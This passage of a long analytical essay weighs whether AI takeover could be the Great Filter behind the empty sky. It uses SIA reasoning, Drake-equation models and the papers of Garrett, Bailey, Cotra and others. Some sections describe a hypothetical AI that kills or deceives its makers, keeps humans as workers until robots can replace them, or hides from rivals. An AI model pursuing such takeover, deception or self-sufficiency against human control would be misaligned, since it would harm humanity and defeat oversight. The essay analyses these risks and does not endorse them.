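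The update is almost entirely to our estimate of how often life begins. Depending on the evidence, the median estimate of the share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and $10^{37}$, while the median estimate of how long a detectable civilisation lasts falls by a factor of 2 at most. $C$ and $t$ changed in the same way in the worked example, but on a far smaller scale. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence provides "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

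They say that conclusion could change if uncertainty about the early steps shrank to about seven orders of magnitude, or if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable were also radically uncertain. A believer in a late filter could reasonably press the second point, since nobody has observed what becomes of civilisations with advanced technology. But a late filter has to stop practically every civilisation, and it is easier to believe that a chemical accident has odds of one in $10^{30}$ than that alien societies, with all their differences, fail that consistently. On this evidence, the forecaster can fairly safely give up the late filter, and most of the reason to fear AI remains.

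### Weighting worlds by their observers

The calculations so far use the sky as the only evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is also evidence. In the worked example, the number of observers in our situation is proportional to $C$. A world with a $C$ of 1,000 therefore gets 100,000 times as much weight as a world with a $C$ of 0.01.

The world in which civilisations are common and often expand still has almost no probability, because that much extra weight is far too small to offset the factor of $e^{-100}$. But the world in which they are common and rarely expand, which had a probability of 15.5% before, is now about 37,000 times as probable as each of the two nearly uninhabited worlds, and its probability rises to 99.995%. Since $t$ is 0.001 in that world, the probability that $t$ is 0.1 falls to about 0.003%.

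This collapse requires both pieces of evidence. SIA alone would leave the probability of the higher $t$ at 50%, because the number of observers at our level doesn't depend on what happens to them afterwards. But SIA also makes it nearly certain that civilisations were common, and if the sky is still empty, they must rarely expand.

Grace (2010) used this reasoning in *SIA doomsday* to argue that the filter lies ahead. Hanson retells her argument in *Very Bad News* with three imaginary worlds of three planets each. The filter comes before life in one world, before intelligence in another, and before the colonisation of space in the third. Five of the nine planets reach our stage, and three of those five are in the world where the filter comes latest. If we are equally likely to be on any of the five, we are probably in that world. Hanson, who already accepted SIA, wrote that Grace's argument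 led him to drastically increase his estimate of existential risk and made him far more eager to improve our refuges.

With realistic numbers, the effect is much greater. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu quotes an example in which Grace gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that half of the filter lies ahead. After applying SIA, she would be fairly confident that it does.

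Grace then combined this with her point that a spreading AI would itself have passed the filter. If the filter probably lies ahead and such an AI can't be the cause, then something else will probably stop us before any such AI can spread. A commenter under *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, her summary of her thesis, concluded that AI deserves less concern relative to other existential risks than we would otherwise give it. This isn't reassuring, because the argument lowers the risk of a takeover by raising the risk that something else stops us first.

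### Should we accept SIA?

Much here depends on SIA, a rule of reasoning that many philosophers reject. Its main attraction is that it blocks the *doomsday argument*, an older argument for pessimism. That argument holds that humanity probably won't last for a very long time, because if it did, we would be surprisingly early members of it. Xu illustrates SIA's answer with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This favours heads by a hundred to one, because all of the ten people would be in those rooms but only 1% of the thousand would. But before you check your room number, SIA favours tails by a hundred to one, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel exactly.

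They don't cancel in the case of the filter. Grace discusses the difference in *SIA and the two-dimensional doomsday argument*. The extra people implied by a late filter live on other planets at our own stage of development, so our position is not evidence against our being among them.

Rejecting SIA may not avoid her conclusion either. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace also examined two rival principles. The self-sampling assumption favours worlds in which people like us make up a large share of observers of some chosen kind. Full non-indexical conditioning favours worlds in which someone is likely to have exactly our experiences, and it usually gives results similar to SIA's. She found that all three principles generally increase the expected size of the filter ahead, though the results of the self-sampling assumption depend on which kind of observers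 one counts.

Verendel and Häggström, by contrast, leave our existence out of their calculation. Following Bostrom, they reason that every observer will find that its own species has evolved, however improbable that was, so we can't infer the odds from the fact that we evolved. They add that the question is still open. On their view, the first result of the worked example, 42%, stands.

Another objection to SIA is that it lets us settle questions about physics without doing experiments. Xu retells a case of Bostrom's in which physicists have two equally good theories of everything, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the more populous theory a trillion times more likely. Xu also repeats an example by Olson and Toby Ord about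 how fast civilisations can expand. If the engineering evidence leaves you undecided between a top speed of a tenth of light speed and one of nine tenths, then under SIA you should be 99.9% sure of the lower speed, because slow expanders leave room for about a thousand times as many young civilisations like ours. The 0.003% in the worked example comes from the same kind of reasoning, so someone who finds the philosopher ridiculous should also find that number hard to take seriously.

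Stuart Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument but withdrew his support in *SIA won't doom you*. He imagines four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilisations at our level as the other. SIA raises the probability of the larger world in each pair to a third and lowers that of the smaller to a sixth, so the chance of a late filter is still a half. Grace replied that he got this result by making large worlds with early filters as likely as smaller worlds with late ones. She argued that SIA still makes a late filter more likely for worlds of any given size.

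Armstrong's point about timing is harder to answer. Life might take several billion years to develop everywhere, so that many civilisations are reaching our level at about the same time as us. Such a universe would contain a huge number of observers in our situation, which SIA favours, and its sky would be empty because nobody had yet had time to expand. In the worked example's terms, there would be many present civilisations but a low $C$, and $t$ could be arbitrarily high. A commenter objected that the number of civilisations would have to rise very suddenly, at just the right time. Armstrong agreed that such a universe was very unlikely, but SIA makes unlikely universes likely if they contain enough observers, so this one can't be ruled out for its improbability alone. He expected that a full analysis would still find a slightly higher chance of doom.

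Xu's own objection, developed in interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, accepts SIA but draws the opposite conclusion from it. A civilisation that had settled many galaxies could run simulations of earlier periods, containing vast numbers of people who believe they live on a young planet under an empty sky. If those people are conscious, they are also observers in our apparent situation. Suppose that such a civilisation produced a trillion times as many of these observers per galaxy as would exist in a galaxy full of young civilisations that never expanded. SIA would then favour expansion over a late filter by a trillion to one. Anyone who accepts SIA should then believe that we are in a simulation, and could infer little from it about where the filter lies in the world outside. In the discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a modeller likewise reports that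 SIA does not imply doom once the model includes simulations of people like us.

Someone who accepts Grace's argument can't easily reject the conclusion that we are simulated just because it seems absurd. The argument already requires us to let enormous numbers of possible observers outweigh our ordinary judgement, and Xu, who doesn't endorse SIA himself, sees no consistent way to include only the biological ones. Unless someone can show that simulations of this kind are impossible, or that their inhabitants don't count, SIA is a poor reason for the forecaster to stop worrying about AI.

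### Expansion by makers and expansion by AI

Suppose the forecaster nevertheless becomes convinced that civilisations were common and that $t$ is very low. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues roughly that AI takeovers must then be rare. If AIs elsewhere had seized their planets and kept growing, we should see stars changing or disappearing. We don't, so something probably stops the growth before AI gets that far. A commenter replied that we also see no trace of civilisations that survived their AI, and asked whether an AI that had destroyed its makers would be more likely to expand than makers who had survived.

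The commenter's question identifies the missing premise. Let $a$ be the chance that a civilisation at our level loses its planet to AI, and $m$ the chance that its makers come through with their own AI under control. The remaining civilisations meet some other end and leave nothing that could expand, a group that includes any whose AI perishes along with them. If $e_a$ and $e_m$ are the chances of visible expansion after a takeover and after survival, then

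$$t = a\,e_a + m\,e_m.$$

If there have been a thousand past civilisations and the sky is empty, $t$ can't be much more than 0.001. It could be that small for several reasons.

If takeover AIs and surviving makers both always expand, then $a + m$ can't exceed about 0.001, and something else must stop at least about 99.9% of civilisations. A takeover is then very unlikely, but so is a good outcome, and the silence doesn't indicate which is more likely. A forecaster who thought a takeover twice as likely as survival should still think so.

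If takeover AIs always expand and surviving makers almost never do, $a$ still can't exceed about 0.001, but $m$ could be almost 1, so an empty sky is reassuring evidence against takeover. If instead surviving makers always expand and takeover AIs almost never do, $m$ has to be tiny while $a$ could be almost 1, so an empty sky is evidence that AI usually takes over.

The forecaster can therefore count the silence as evidence that we will keep control only by assuming that AIs which take over expand visibly much more often than makers who keep control. Without SIA, even this assumption would not change the forecaster's estimate much. If every takeover leads to expansion and no makers who keep control ever expand, $t$ is the chance of a takeover, and the worked example applies unchanged. The empty sky lowers the probability that this chance is one in ten, rather than one in a thousand, from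 50% to 42%.

The premise has some merit, because an AI that seizes a planet probably wants a great deal, whereas people in control of their own future might decide that one solar system is enough, or agree to leave the rest of the Galaxy alone. But makers who survive would also have powerful AI and the same uses for matter and energy. They would be more likely than a single all-powerful AI to include a few dissenters who wanted to leave, and a few would be enough to start an expansion. If even one surviving civilisation in a hundred expanded, $m$ could be no more than about 0.1, and at least nine civilisations in ten would have to come to some other end. The silence is good news only if practically every civilisation that keeps control of its AI also stays at home, or at least out of sight.

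## An AI disaster that leaves no intelligence behind

If an AI kills its makers and then perishes, their planet ends up as quiet as one whose inhabitants died in a war. AI could explain why we detect no other civilisations if this happened nearly everywhere, or if the AIs survived but never expanded visibly. The best-known case for AI as the filter is Garrett's (2024) *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early in their technical history.

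### Garrett's argument

Garrett describes two ways in which AI could ruin a civilisation. The first is war, because rival groups are likely to use AI as a weapon long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Once AI controls weapons and makes defence decisions in real time, a conflict could escalate far beyond what either side intended, perhaps into a nuclear war that destroys the AI along with its makers. In his summary for The Conversation, Garrett imagines nations handing power to autonomous systems that compete with one another and end up destroying the whole civilisation, "including the AI systems themselves".

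The other danger is takeover by a superintelligence, which might regard its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and remove them, for instance with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that the makers could save themselves by merging with their machines, since he can't see what the AI would gain from bodies that need constant upkeep, think slowly and cope badly with harsh environments.

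A species that lives on several planets could survive either disaster, but Garrett thinks AI nearly always comes before such settlement. Progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing power, and AI can speed up its own improvement. Settling another planet takes a great deal of energy and better materials, and the settlers must stay healthy and govern themselves in a deadly environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive on Earth within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement elsewhere may take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilisations to face the same mismatch, although he notes the irony that AI will probably be a key tool for getting into space.

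This gives him a lifetime, $L$, of 100 to 200 years for a civilisation that communicates by radio. He puts it into the Drake equation:

$$N = (R_* f_p n_e)(f_l f_i f_t)L \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01L.$$

The first bracket contains the astronomical factors, and Garrett considers its value, 0.1 a year, fairly well established. The second contains the factors for life, intelligence and technology, and he calls his value for it highly optimistic. The result is one or two radio civilisations in the Galaxy at any time. In The Conversation, he counts the lifetime from 1960, when humans could first send and receive signals between the stars, to 2040, when he estimates superintelligence will arrive. This lifetime of 80 years would bring $N$ down to 0.8.

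### Does the silence require such short lives?

Garrett takes his estimate of how long civilisations last from his AI scenario, but the failure of radio searches is also compatible with far longer lifetimes. One or two civilisations would certainly be hard to find, but in Crawford's example the Galaxy has a thousand at once and the nearest is still plausibly out of reach of present searches. At Garrett's rate of 0.01 new civilisations a year, each would have to last 100,000 years to reach that number.

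Garrett also acknowledges that biologists prefer much lower values for the second bracket. If the value were one in ten million, each civilisation could last ten million years and the Galaxy would still contain an average of 0.1 civilisations. The silence gives us no reason to prefer Garrett's combination of common civilisations and short lifetimes.

Garrett has since offered a different explanation. *Blink and you'll miss it* (Garrett, 2025) keeps the factor of 0.01 but multiplies it by the number of years for which our present instruments could detect a civilisation. If its technology doubles in capability every five years, and improves a millionfold between becoming detectable and becoming undetectable, that takes about twenty doublings, or 100 years. $N$ is then about 1 again, even though the civilisation may survive long afterwards. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026) continues this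 argument. The same formula and nearly the same number therefore fit both a galaxy of dead civilisations and one full of living civilisations that we don't know how to detect.

### Fifty million civilisations

The rate of 0.01 a year is a bigger problem for the AI filter than the lifetime. Over five billion years, that rate would have produced 50 million civilisations in our Galaxy. If one in a million of them had left a successor that spread, there would have been about fifty successors, and the Galaxy is old enough for any of them to have crossed it many times.

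Garrett's account suggests that at least some successors would probably survive. He says that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the Galaxy despite the long journeys. He also finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers to keep it going. On these assumptions, a takeover by virus would produce the machine planet, because it would leave the computers and power stations undamaged. Garrett cites the absence of civilisations spanning whole galaxies as support for a filter. That absence is good evidence for some kind of filter, but it is also evidence that takeovers of this sort have been very rare.

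His conclusion mentions the demise of both biological and post-biological civilisations, but only the war explains why the machines would die too. The war would also have to be extremely thorough, because Hanson doesn't count a disaster as part of the filter if another civilisation later arises on the same planet. If a few thousand people survived and their descendants needed 10,000 years to rebuild, there could be 50,000 further attempts in half a billion years. Each attempt would have to end in another catastrophe before anyone or anything left the planet for good.

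Garrett's explanation would be easier to defend if he gave up his optimistic value for the second bracket. At one in ten million, the Galaxy would have had only about 50 civilisations, and AI could have silenced all of them without being nearly as reliable. But then the early steps would account for nearly all of the filter, and AI for a last factor of about 50 at most. Even that would explain only why our own Galaxy is silent, and fast expanders from other galaxies could have reached us as well.

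### Bailey and the second species

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023) also identifies AI as a candidate, by ruling out other threats. Mark Bailey, who teaches at the National Intelligence University in the United States, wrote the paper for intelligence officers. He cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than one in 87,000. He thinks climate change is slow enough for a civilisation to respond to it. Nuclear weapons require rare expertise, and their owners understand what they could do. AI, by contrast, spreads easily, and even its developers can't fully explain its behaviour.

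The elimination is too quick. A low rate of natural disasters is no evidence that life begins easily. Bailey doubts that life rarely begins, because that would make Earth an unusual planet. But anyone who asks how often life begins must live on a planet where it began, however unusual such planets are.

Bailey's positive argument is that an advanced AI would be like a second intelligent species on the same planet. Modern humans once shared the planet with Neanderthals, who are now extinct. An AI might have any final goal, but Bailey expects most goals to give it reasons to preserve and improve itself and to gather power and resources, which would bring it into conflict with its makers.

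This is a reasonable argument for fearing a takeover, but it explains the silence rather poorly, because an AI that wants to survive and gather resources is the kind most likely to leave its home planet. Replacing one intelligent species with another can also make a planet easier to detect. When the Neanderthals disappeared, for example, the species that replaced them went on to occupy every continent and build radio transmitters, which gave any alien astronomer more to observe.

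Bailey also suggests that one civilisation's AI may have outlived it and may now be moving through the cosmos, killing any biological rivals that reveal themselves. This explanation has an advantage over Garrett's because one successor could silence everybody else, so it doesn't need 50 million separate accidents. Our own survival is only weak evidence against it. Garrett notes that Earth's powerful radio broadcasts began around 1930. Hunters more than about 50 light years away could not yet have heard them and reached us, even at the speed of light.

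But the hunters would be lasting intelligence that had spread through space. They would have replaced their makers, and we would need to explain why they are so hard to see. Bailey's suggestion therefore depends on successors that survive and hide, unlike Garrett's war, which depends on leaving none.

### From one civilisation to all of them

The writer Gavin Leech put numbers on outcomes of this kind in June 2026. For a single civilisation, he estimated the chances of three silent outcomes at 20%, 5% and 2%, or 27% altogether. The obvious reply is that a filter must silence every civilisation. If there had been only ten and their fates were independent, the chance that all ten fell silent in these ways would be

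$$0.27^{10} \approx 0.000002,$$

or about two in a million.

The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that each civilisation's fate is independent of the others'. Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024) describes a bench full of flasks, all containing water from the same source, to which someone is about to add the same unknown chemical. You may have no idea whether it will dissolve, but you would expect it to dissolve in all of the flasks or in none. If you think it has a 27% chance of dissolving in the first flask, you should think it has nearly the same chance of dissolving in all of the first ten.

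The 27% could also express uncertainty about a fact that is the same everywhere. We don't yet know, for example, whether something about superintelligence always makes it destroy itself. Suppose we give such a shared cause a 10% chance, and that without it each civilisation has an independent 18.9% chance of falling silent. The overall chance for one civilisation is still 27%, but the chance that ten civilisations all fall silent is now about 10%. The table adds a third case, in which the shared cause silences 99.9% of civilisations instead of all of them.

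| Assumption | One civilisation silent | All of ten silent | All of 50 million silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fates | 27% | 0.0002% | practically 0 |
| 10% chance of a cause with no exceptions | 27% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% chance of a cause that silences 99.9% | 27% | 9.9% | practically 0 |

With a shared cause, the argument therefore works quite easily for ten civilisations. But Garrett's rate implies 50 million, so the cause must have almost no exceptions. If it worked 99.9% of the time, 50,000 civilisations would still survive.

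Garrett does claim a shared cause. He expects AI to outrun space travel in every civilisation, and thinks that all of them will probably misjudge its effects. This is partly plausible, since physics is the same everywhere and may well make computation easier than spaceflight. However, his civilisations share only a period of danger. Whether a war breaks out during that period, and whether it kills everyone and destroys every machine, depends on things that probably vary a great deal. Some planets will have weaker gravity than Earth, which makes rockets easier to build, or a second habitable world nearby. Some species will have a single government by the time they invent computers, and some will invent things in a different order.

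Garrett recommends strict international regulation of AI, and Bailey recommends a moratorium on some kinds of research. But the more likely these measures are to work, the less plausible AI becomes as the filter, because some of the 50 million would presumably have tried them and survived. Garrett himself thinks effective regulation may be impossible.

Leech's 27% could still be right for a single civilisation. If civilisations are rare, each could face a high risk of an AI disaster that leaves no intelligence behind, even if the sky is empty mainly for other reasons.

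### What an AI needs in order to outlive its makers

Machines might also stop working because nobody is left to maintain them. In the argument about declining populations mentioned earlier, Dougan (2026), *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, claims that machines are tools and will stop working once humanity is extinct. His own forecast makes this hard to believe, because the human population falls to about 10,000 only around the year 3000. That would leave almost a thousand years to build machines that can maintain themselves. A sudden disaster in the near future would leave much less time.

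Cotra (2026) defines the relevant milestone in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would need robots to maintain the power stations, the grid and the buildings that house its computers. It would also have to replace chips as they wore out, which would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits on them with some of the most complicated machines ever built. And it would have to repair and replace both the robots and the factories that make them.

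Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, written with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a much later median estimate of 50 years. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

They differ mainly over the physical world. Lee points out that human hands are full of touch sensors and that human bodies can work for decades and heal themselves. A robot that needs its elbow repaired at the factory every week can't keep a civilisation running. He also imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. It might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge needed to run them, such as which setting stops a particular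 machine from failing, was in those workers' heads.

Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. She expects companies to train AI on the skills of chip workers because it would be profitable, and thinks later systems may be able to work out the rest by trial and error. But she guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people.

An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to account for this dependence. It could keep people alive to do the jobs that robots can't. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the decisions and workers with cameras and earpieces carry them out, and he thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that humans would probably never regain control once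 they had lost it, so an AI could spend as long as it liked on its plans.

The essay responded to a study by the think tank RAND. According to The Sociable, RAND listed four things AI would need to pose a true extinction threat: the aim of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. These requirements make sense for an AI that plans to cause extinction and survive it. Garrett's war doesn't require an AI that aims to cause extinction or is able to survive it. The sterile outcome is therefore much more likely to come from an accident or a conflict than from a competent takeover, though an AI might also kill everyone because it misjudged its readiness or didn't care whether it lasted.

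### How the outcome depends on timing

If everyone died tomorrow, the computers would soon stop too, whatever the cause of death. The cause would matter more later, as AI came to depend less on people. In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra divides that transition into three stages. AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when it can produce at least something there without human help, *parity* when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the humans, and *supremacy* when the work would go faster without humans.

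If a planet's AIs had only just reached adequacy in making chips, power and robots, a plague that killed their makers might leave the machines barely functioning and slowly rebuilding. A nuclear war that also destroyed most of the factories could easily wipe out both makers and machines. By the time of supremacy, the machines would have much more spare capacity. But if it were all on one planet, a war between rival AIs could still destroy everything, even if the makers were long dead.

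That danger lasts until some self-sustaining industry exists elsewhere. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts the filter at this point, one step later than Garrett does. To pass it, a civilization needs AI that can manage very long projects, robots that can build and repair, computers that last for centuries, and the ability to use local materials, make critical parts and launch probes to other stars. The paper roughly estimates that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. This is a better deadline than Garrett's for explaining the silence, because the first lasting settlement off the planet counts whether or not it contains any of the AI's makers.

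How dangerous would those years have to be? If $h$ is the yearly risk of a disaster that destroys both makers and machines, and both stay on one planet for $T$ years, the chance of getting through is

$$e^{-hT}.$$

With $T$ at 200 years, that chance falls to one in 50 million when the risk is about 8.9% a year. This is the risk of total destruction, with no survivors who could rebuild. Such a risk may seem possible for a civilisation with superhuman weapons, but nearly every civilisation would have to face it for the full two centuries. If just one civilisation in a thousand faced half that risk, about seven of them would get through. Reaching space faster would also let more through, since halving $T$ raises the chance of survival as much as halving $h$.

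### Would other planets be a refuge?

Garrett's other remedy is to settle more planets as soon as possible. If AI ruined one, the people on the others could survive and learn from the mistake. He also suggests that remote outposts could be used to test advanced AI in isolation.

This is good advice for surviving a war on Earth, provided that the settlement can manage alone. A town on Mars that needs air and imports its chips, medicines and spare parts would be as dependent on people elsewhere as an AI that needs human power engineers. Lee expects even a highly automated economy to need far more than a few thousand people, because it involves so many different jobs in so many places. For a long time, a settlement probably couldn't survive without Earth.

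A hostile superintelligence would be much harder to escape by settling other planets. Garrett says machines are better suited to space than their makers, so an AI that had taken over Earth could follow the settlers wherever they went. At Cotra's stage of supremacy, humans would be worse than useless at any physical task, including launching spacecraft and transforming planets. The AI might not even need a spacecraft, since a radio signal reaches Mars in about 3 to 22 minutes. A settlement that relied on computers for its air and water would be vulnerable to anything that could break into them. If the settlement ran the same AI as Earth, the danger would have been there from the start.

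More planets can even increase this kind of risk. If five worlds each build their own advanced AI, with an independent 10% chance of disaster on each, and every disaster stays where it starts, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. If a single hostile AI can reach and destroy the other worlds, that chance rises to 41%, compared with 10% for a civilisation that stayed on one planet and built one AI. Garrett's isolated test sites would therefore help only if they could contain the AI under test, and containing a superintelligence at a distance may be no easier than containing it at home.

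## An AI that outlives its makers but stays unseen

Suppose an AI kills its makers but never leaves their planet. It covers the planet with computers, powers them with the light of one star and keeps running for billions of years. By Hanson's test, the takeover acts as a filter just as effectively as a war that kills everything down to the microbes, because nothing from that planet will ever spread visibly. Yet the makers are the only intelligence that has died out, and far more thinking may be happening on the planet than before.

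If nearly all takeovers left behind an AI that stayed unseen, AI could explain the silence without Garrett's war, because the machines wouldn't have to perish too. But it is hard to explain why practically every AI would stay unseen, and most of the proposed explanations apply equally well to AIs whose makers are still alive.

### Would a rational AI bother to expand?

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested one reason in May 2026, in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. Sergey Ivliev summarised the argument a month later in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Popov argues that a civilisation eventually becomes too complex for its members to steer, so they hand more and more of the big decisions to AI. If the main motives for settling the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would see little point in it and drop the project. The makers could live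 on comfortably under the AI's management, but it would still have replaced them if they had lost control.

Ivliev agrees that AI might put an end to heroic voyages and planted flags, but objects that what is rational depends on what you want. An AI that wants to survive, preserve knowledge or study other living worlds has practical reasons to send something to the stars. Popov's argument therefore applies only to AIs with no use for anything outside their own system, and an AI can be rational without having such modest goals.

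Martin Rees and Mario Livio make a related suggestion in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024). They argue that machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", because natural selection won't drive their evolution. However, *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers is unlikely to lose all interest in expansion afterwards. Rees and Livio's claim is also too weak to explain the silence, which would require that machines almost never expand.

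### Turning inward

In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the *transcension hypothesis*, which says that advanced civilisations move inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computers, and eventually leave the visible universe. Moving inward has some appeal for an AI that cares about thinking quickly, because the parts of a small, dense computer can exchange signals almost at once, whereas a signal to the nearest star and back would take more than eight years.

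The trouble is that a computer in one place can be lost all at once. Ivliev writes the case for backups as

$$pV > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, $V$ is the value it puts on its own survival, and $c$ is the cost of sending backups elsewhere, as a share of its energy budget. Suppose an AI values its survival at no more than its whole budget, so that $V$ is 1, and backups cost a billionth of that. They are worth sending if $p$ is greater than one in a billion. To prefer inward computing down to the very last watt, an AI would have to face no such risk at all or not care about the future.

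The inequality leaves out a risk that might matter more to an AI than energy use. A backup with all the AI's abilities could become a rival, particularly if its goals changed during thousands of years of near-isolation. Ivliev proposes sending probes that can't copy themselves, or can do so only a few times under strict controls. That would reduce the danger, but probes this limited may not be able to restore what was lost.

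In 1998, Hanson considered the similar possibility that advanced life can easily create "baby universes" with unlimited matter and energy. He noted that this alone would not explain the silence, because some would still prefer to colonize the stars. The explanation works only if making a baby universe also stops ordinary colonists from getting away, perhaps by setting off an explosion on the scale of a supernova, and does so very consistently.

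### Waiting for a colder universe

Another proposal is that the AIs are asleep. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković put forward the *aestivation hypothesis* in 2017, naming it after the summer equivalent of hibernation. It starts from a physical limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, so a store of energy $E$ pays for at most

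$$\frac{E}{kT\ln 2}$$

erasures. Halve the temperature and you can erase twice as many bits. Since the universe cools as it expands, a civilisation that wants to do as much computing as possible might gather its resources, shut down nearly everything and wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković estimated that it could do up to $10^{30}$ times as much computing in the far future.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel found a mistake in this argument in 2019. The calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by releasing heat into the background of space. But the universe today is full of matter far from its most disordered state, and a computer can transfer its disorder to that matter instead. Each bit erased uses up one bit of that matter's capacity to absorb disorder, whatever the temperature of space, so a civilisation gains nothing by waiting.

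The hypothesis may explain why an AI would do little computing now, but even if the gain were real, I doubt it would explain why the stars are still shining. An AI saving energy for the far future would have good reason to spread early and put out as many stars as it could before going dormant, because any left burning would waste energy it could use later. It would also need some protection from any AI that stayed active.

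### Hiding from rivals

An AI might also keep quiet to avoid being destroyed, and the hunters that Bailey imagines would give it good reason to. This is the "dark forest" idea, named after a novel by Liu Cixin in which any civilisation that reveals itself is likely to be destroyed by another that can't be sure of its intentions.

Hanson replies that he can see why someone might send probes to hunt down and destroy other life, but not why those probes wouldn't also colonise the systems they visited, if that took little effort. Colonies would supply more probes and deny resources to competitors, and the senders would have little to lose if the probes could hide their origin. So hunters numerous enough to frighten a whole galaxy into silence should themselves be easy to see.

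Staying at home is also a poor way to hide. NASA plans to use its Habitable Worlds Observatory to look for oxygen and methane in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Earth's air has contained plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, so a hostile civilization with better telescopes could have identified it as a target long before anyone here built a computer. An AI that feared being found would be safer if it scattered itself among cold, lifeless places where nobody would think to look. Fear is therefore a fairly good reason for an AI to build small, dark outposts, but a much weaker reason to keep a single home.

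### How cheaply an AI could spread

Ivliev accepts that advanced AIs may be quiet, but denies that all of them would stay at home, largely because leaving would cost so little. He imagines a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

$$\tfrac12 mv^2 \approx 4.5\times10^{13}\ \text{joules},$$

or about 12.5 GWh, which a large nuclear reactor generates in roughly half a day. The probe could reach a star 100 light years away in 10,000 years and cross the Galaxy's disk in about ten million, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. Faster probes would need more energy but much less time.

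The 12.5 GWh is only the probe's kinetic energy. A real launch would waste a good deal more, and the probe would need some way to stop. It is also far from obvious that the beginnings of an industry could fit into ten kilograms. But even if a probe needed a thousand times as much energy, one reactor could supply it in about a year and a half.

There are roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years, so a civilisation could send a probe to each of them by launching one a year for 10,000 years. Ivliev calculates that if each successful probe then built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. He expects them to be hard to notice because they would be small, spend most of their time dormant, communicate rarely, keep away from living worlds and limit their own copying.

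In his view, almost any civilisation with this ability would have some reason to use it. So he thinks the most likely explanation for the lack of probes here is that no such civilisation arose within reach of us, rather than that the Galaxy is full of AIs that prefer to stay quiet.

### A galaxy full of AIs

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) takes the opposite view, that AIs may already be all around us. The study uses two linked versions of the Drake equation, one for biological civilisations and one for AIs. Like Sandberg and colleagues, De Visscher draws each factor at random from a chosen range and repeats the calculation at least 100,000 times.

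De Visscher treats creating an AI as an additional step, about as hard as developing interstellar communication. He puts the chance that an intelligent species develops interstellar communication between 1 in 100 and 1, and the chance that it builds an AI capable of it as low as 1 in 10,000. AIs make up for this by lasting longer. In the base case, the median lifetime is a million years for an AI and a thousand for a biological civilisation.

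| Median lifetimes | AI dominates | Biological life dominates | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 million years, biological 1,000 | 48.2% | 15.7% | 36.1% |
| Both 1 million years | 48.0% | 29.1% | 22.9% |
| AI 100 million years, biological 1,000 | 75.0% | 3.4% | 21.6% |

AI dominates most of the simulated galaxies only when its lifetime is very long. In the base case, it dominates slightly less than half of them, or about three quarters of the occupied ones.

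Much of this result comes from how De Visscher classifies galaxies. A galaxy counts as dominated by AI whenever the equation gives more than one AI, however many biological civilisations it also contains. When both kinds last equally long, biological civilisations are about a hundred times as numerous, but AI still "dominates" 48% of galaxies. De Visscher justifies this rule by assuming that an AI would spread much faster than living things, which the model does not test.

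The other important assumption is about how often life begins. De Visscher leaves out most of the extremely low probabilities that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed, because theories in which life is that rare are hard to test. When De Visscher ran a version in which life begins far less often, about 95% of galaxies were empty, 3.5% had an AI, and 1.5% had only biological life. The simulations are decent support for the claim that anyone we find will probably be artificial, but much weaker support for the claim that anyone is there.

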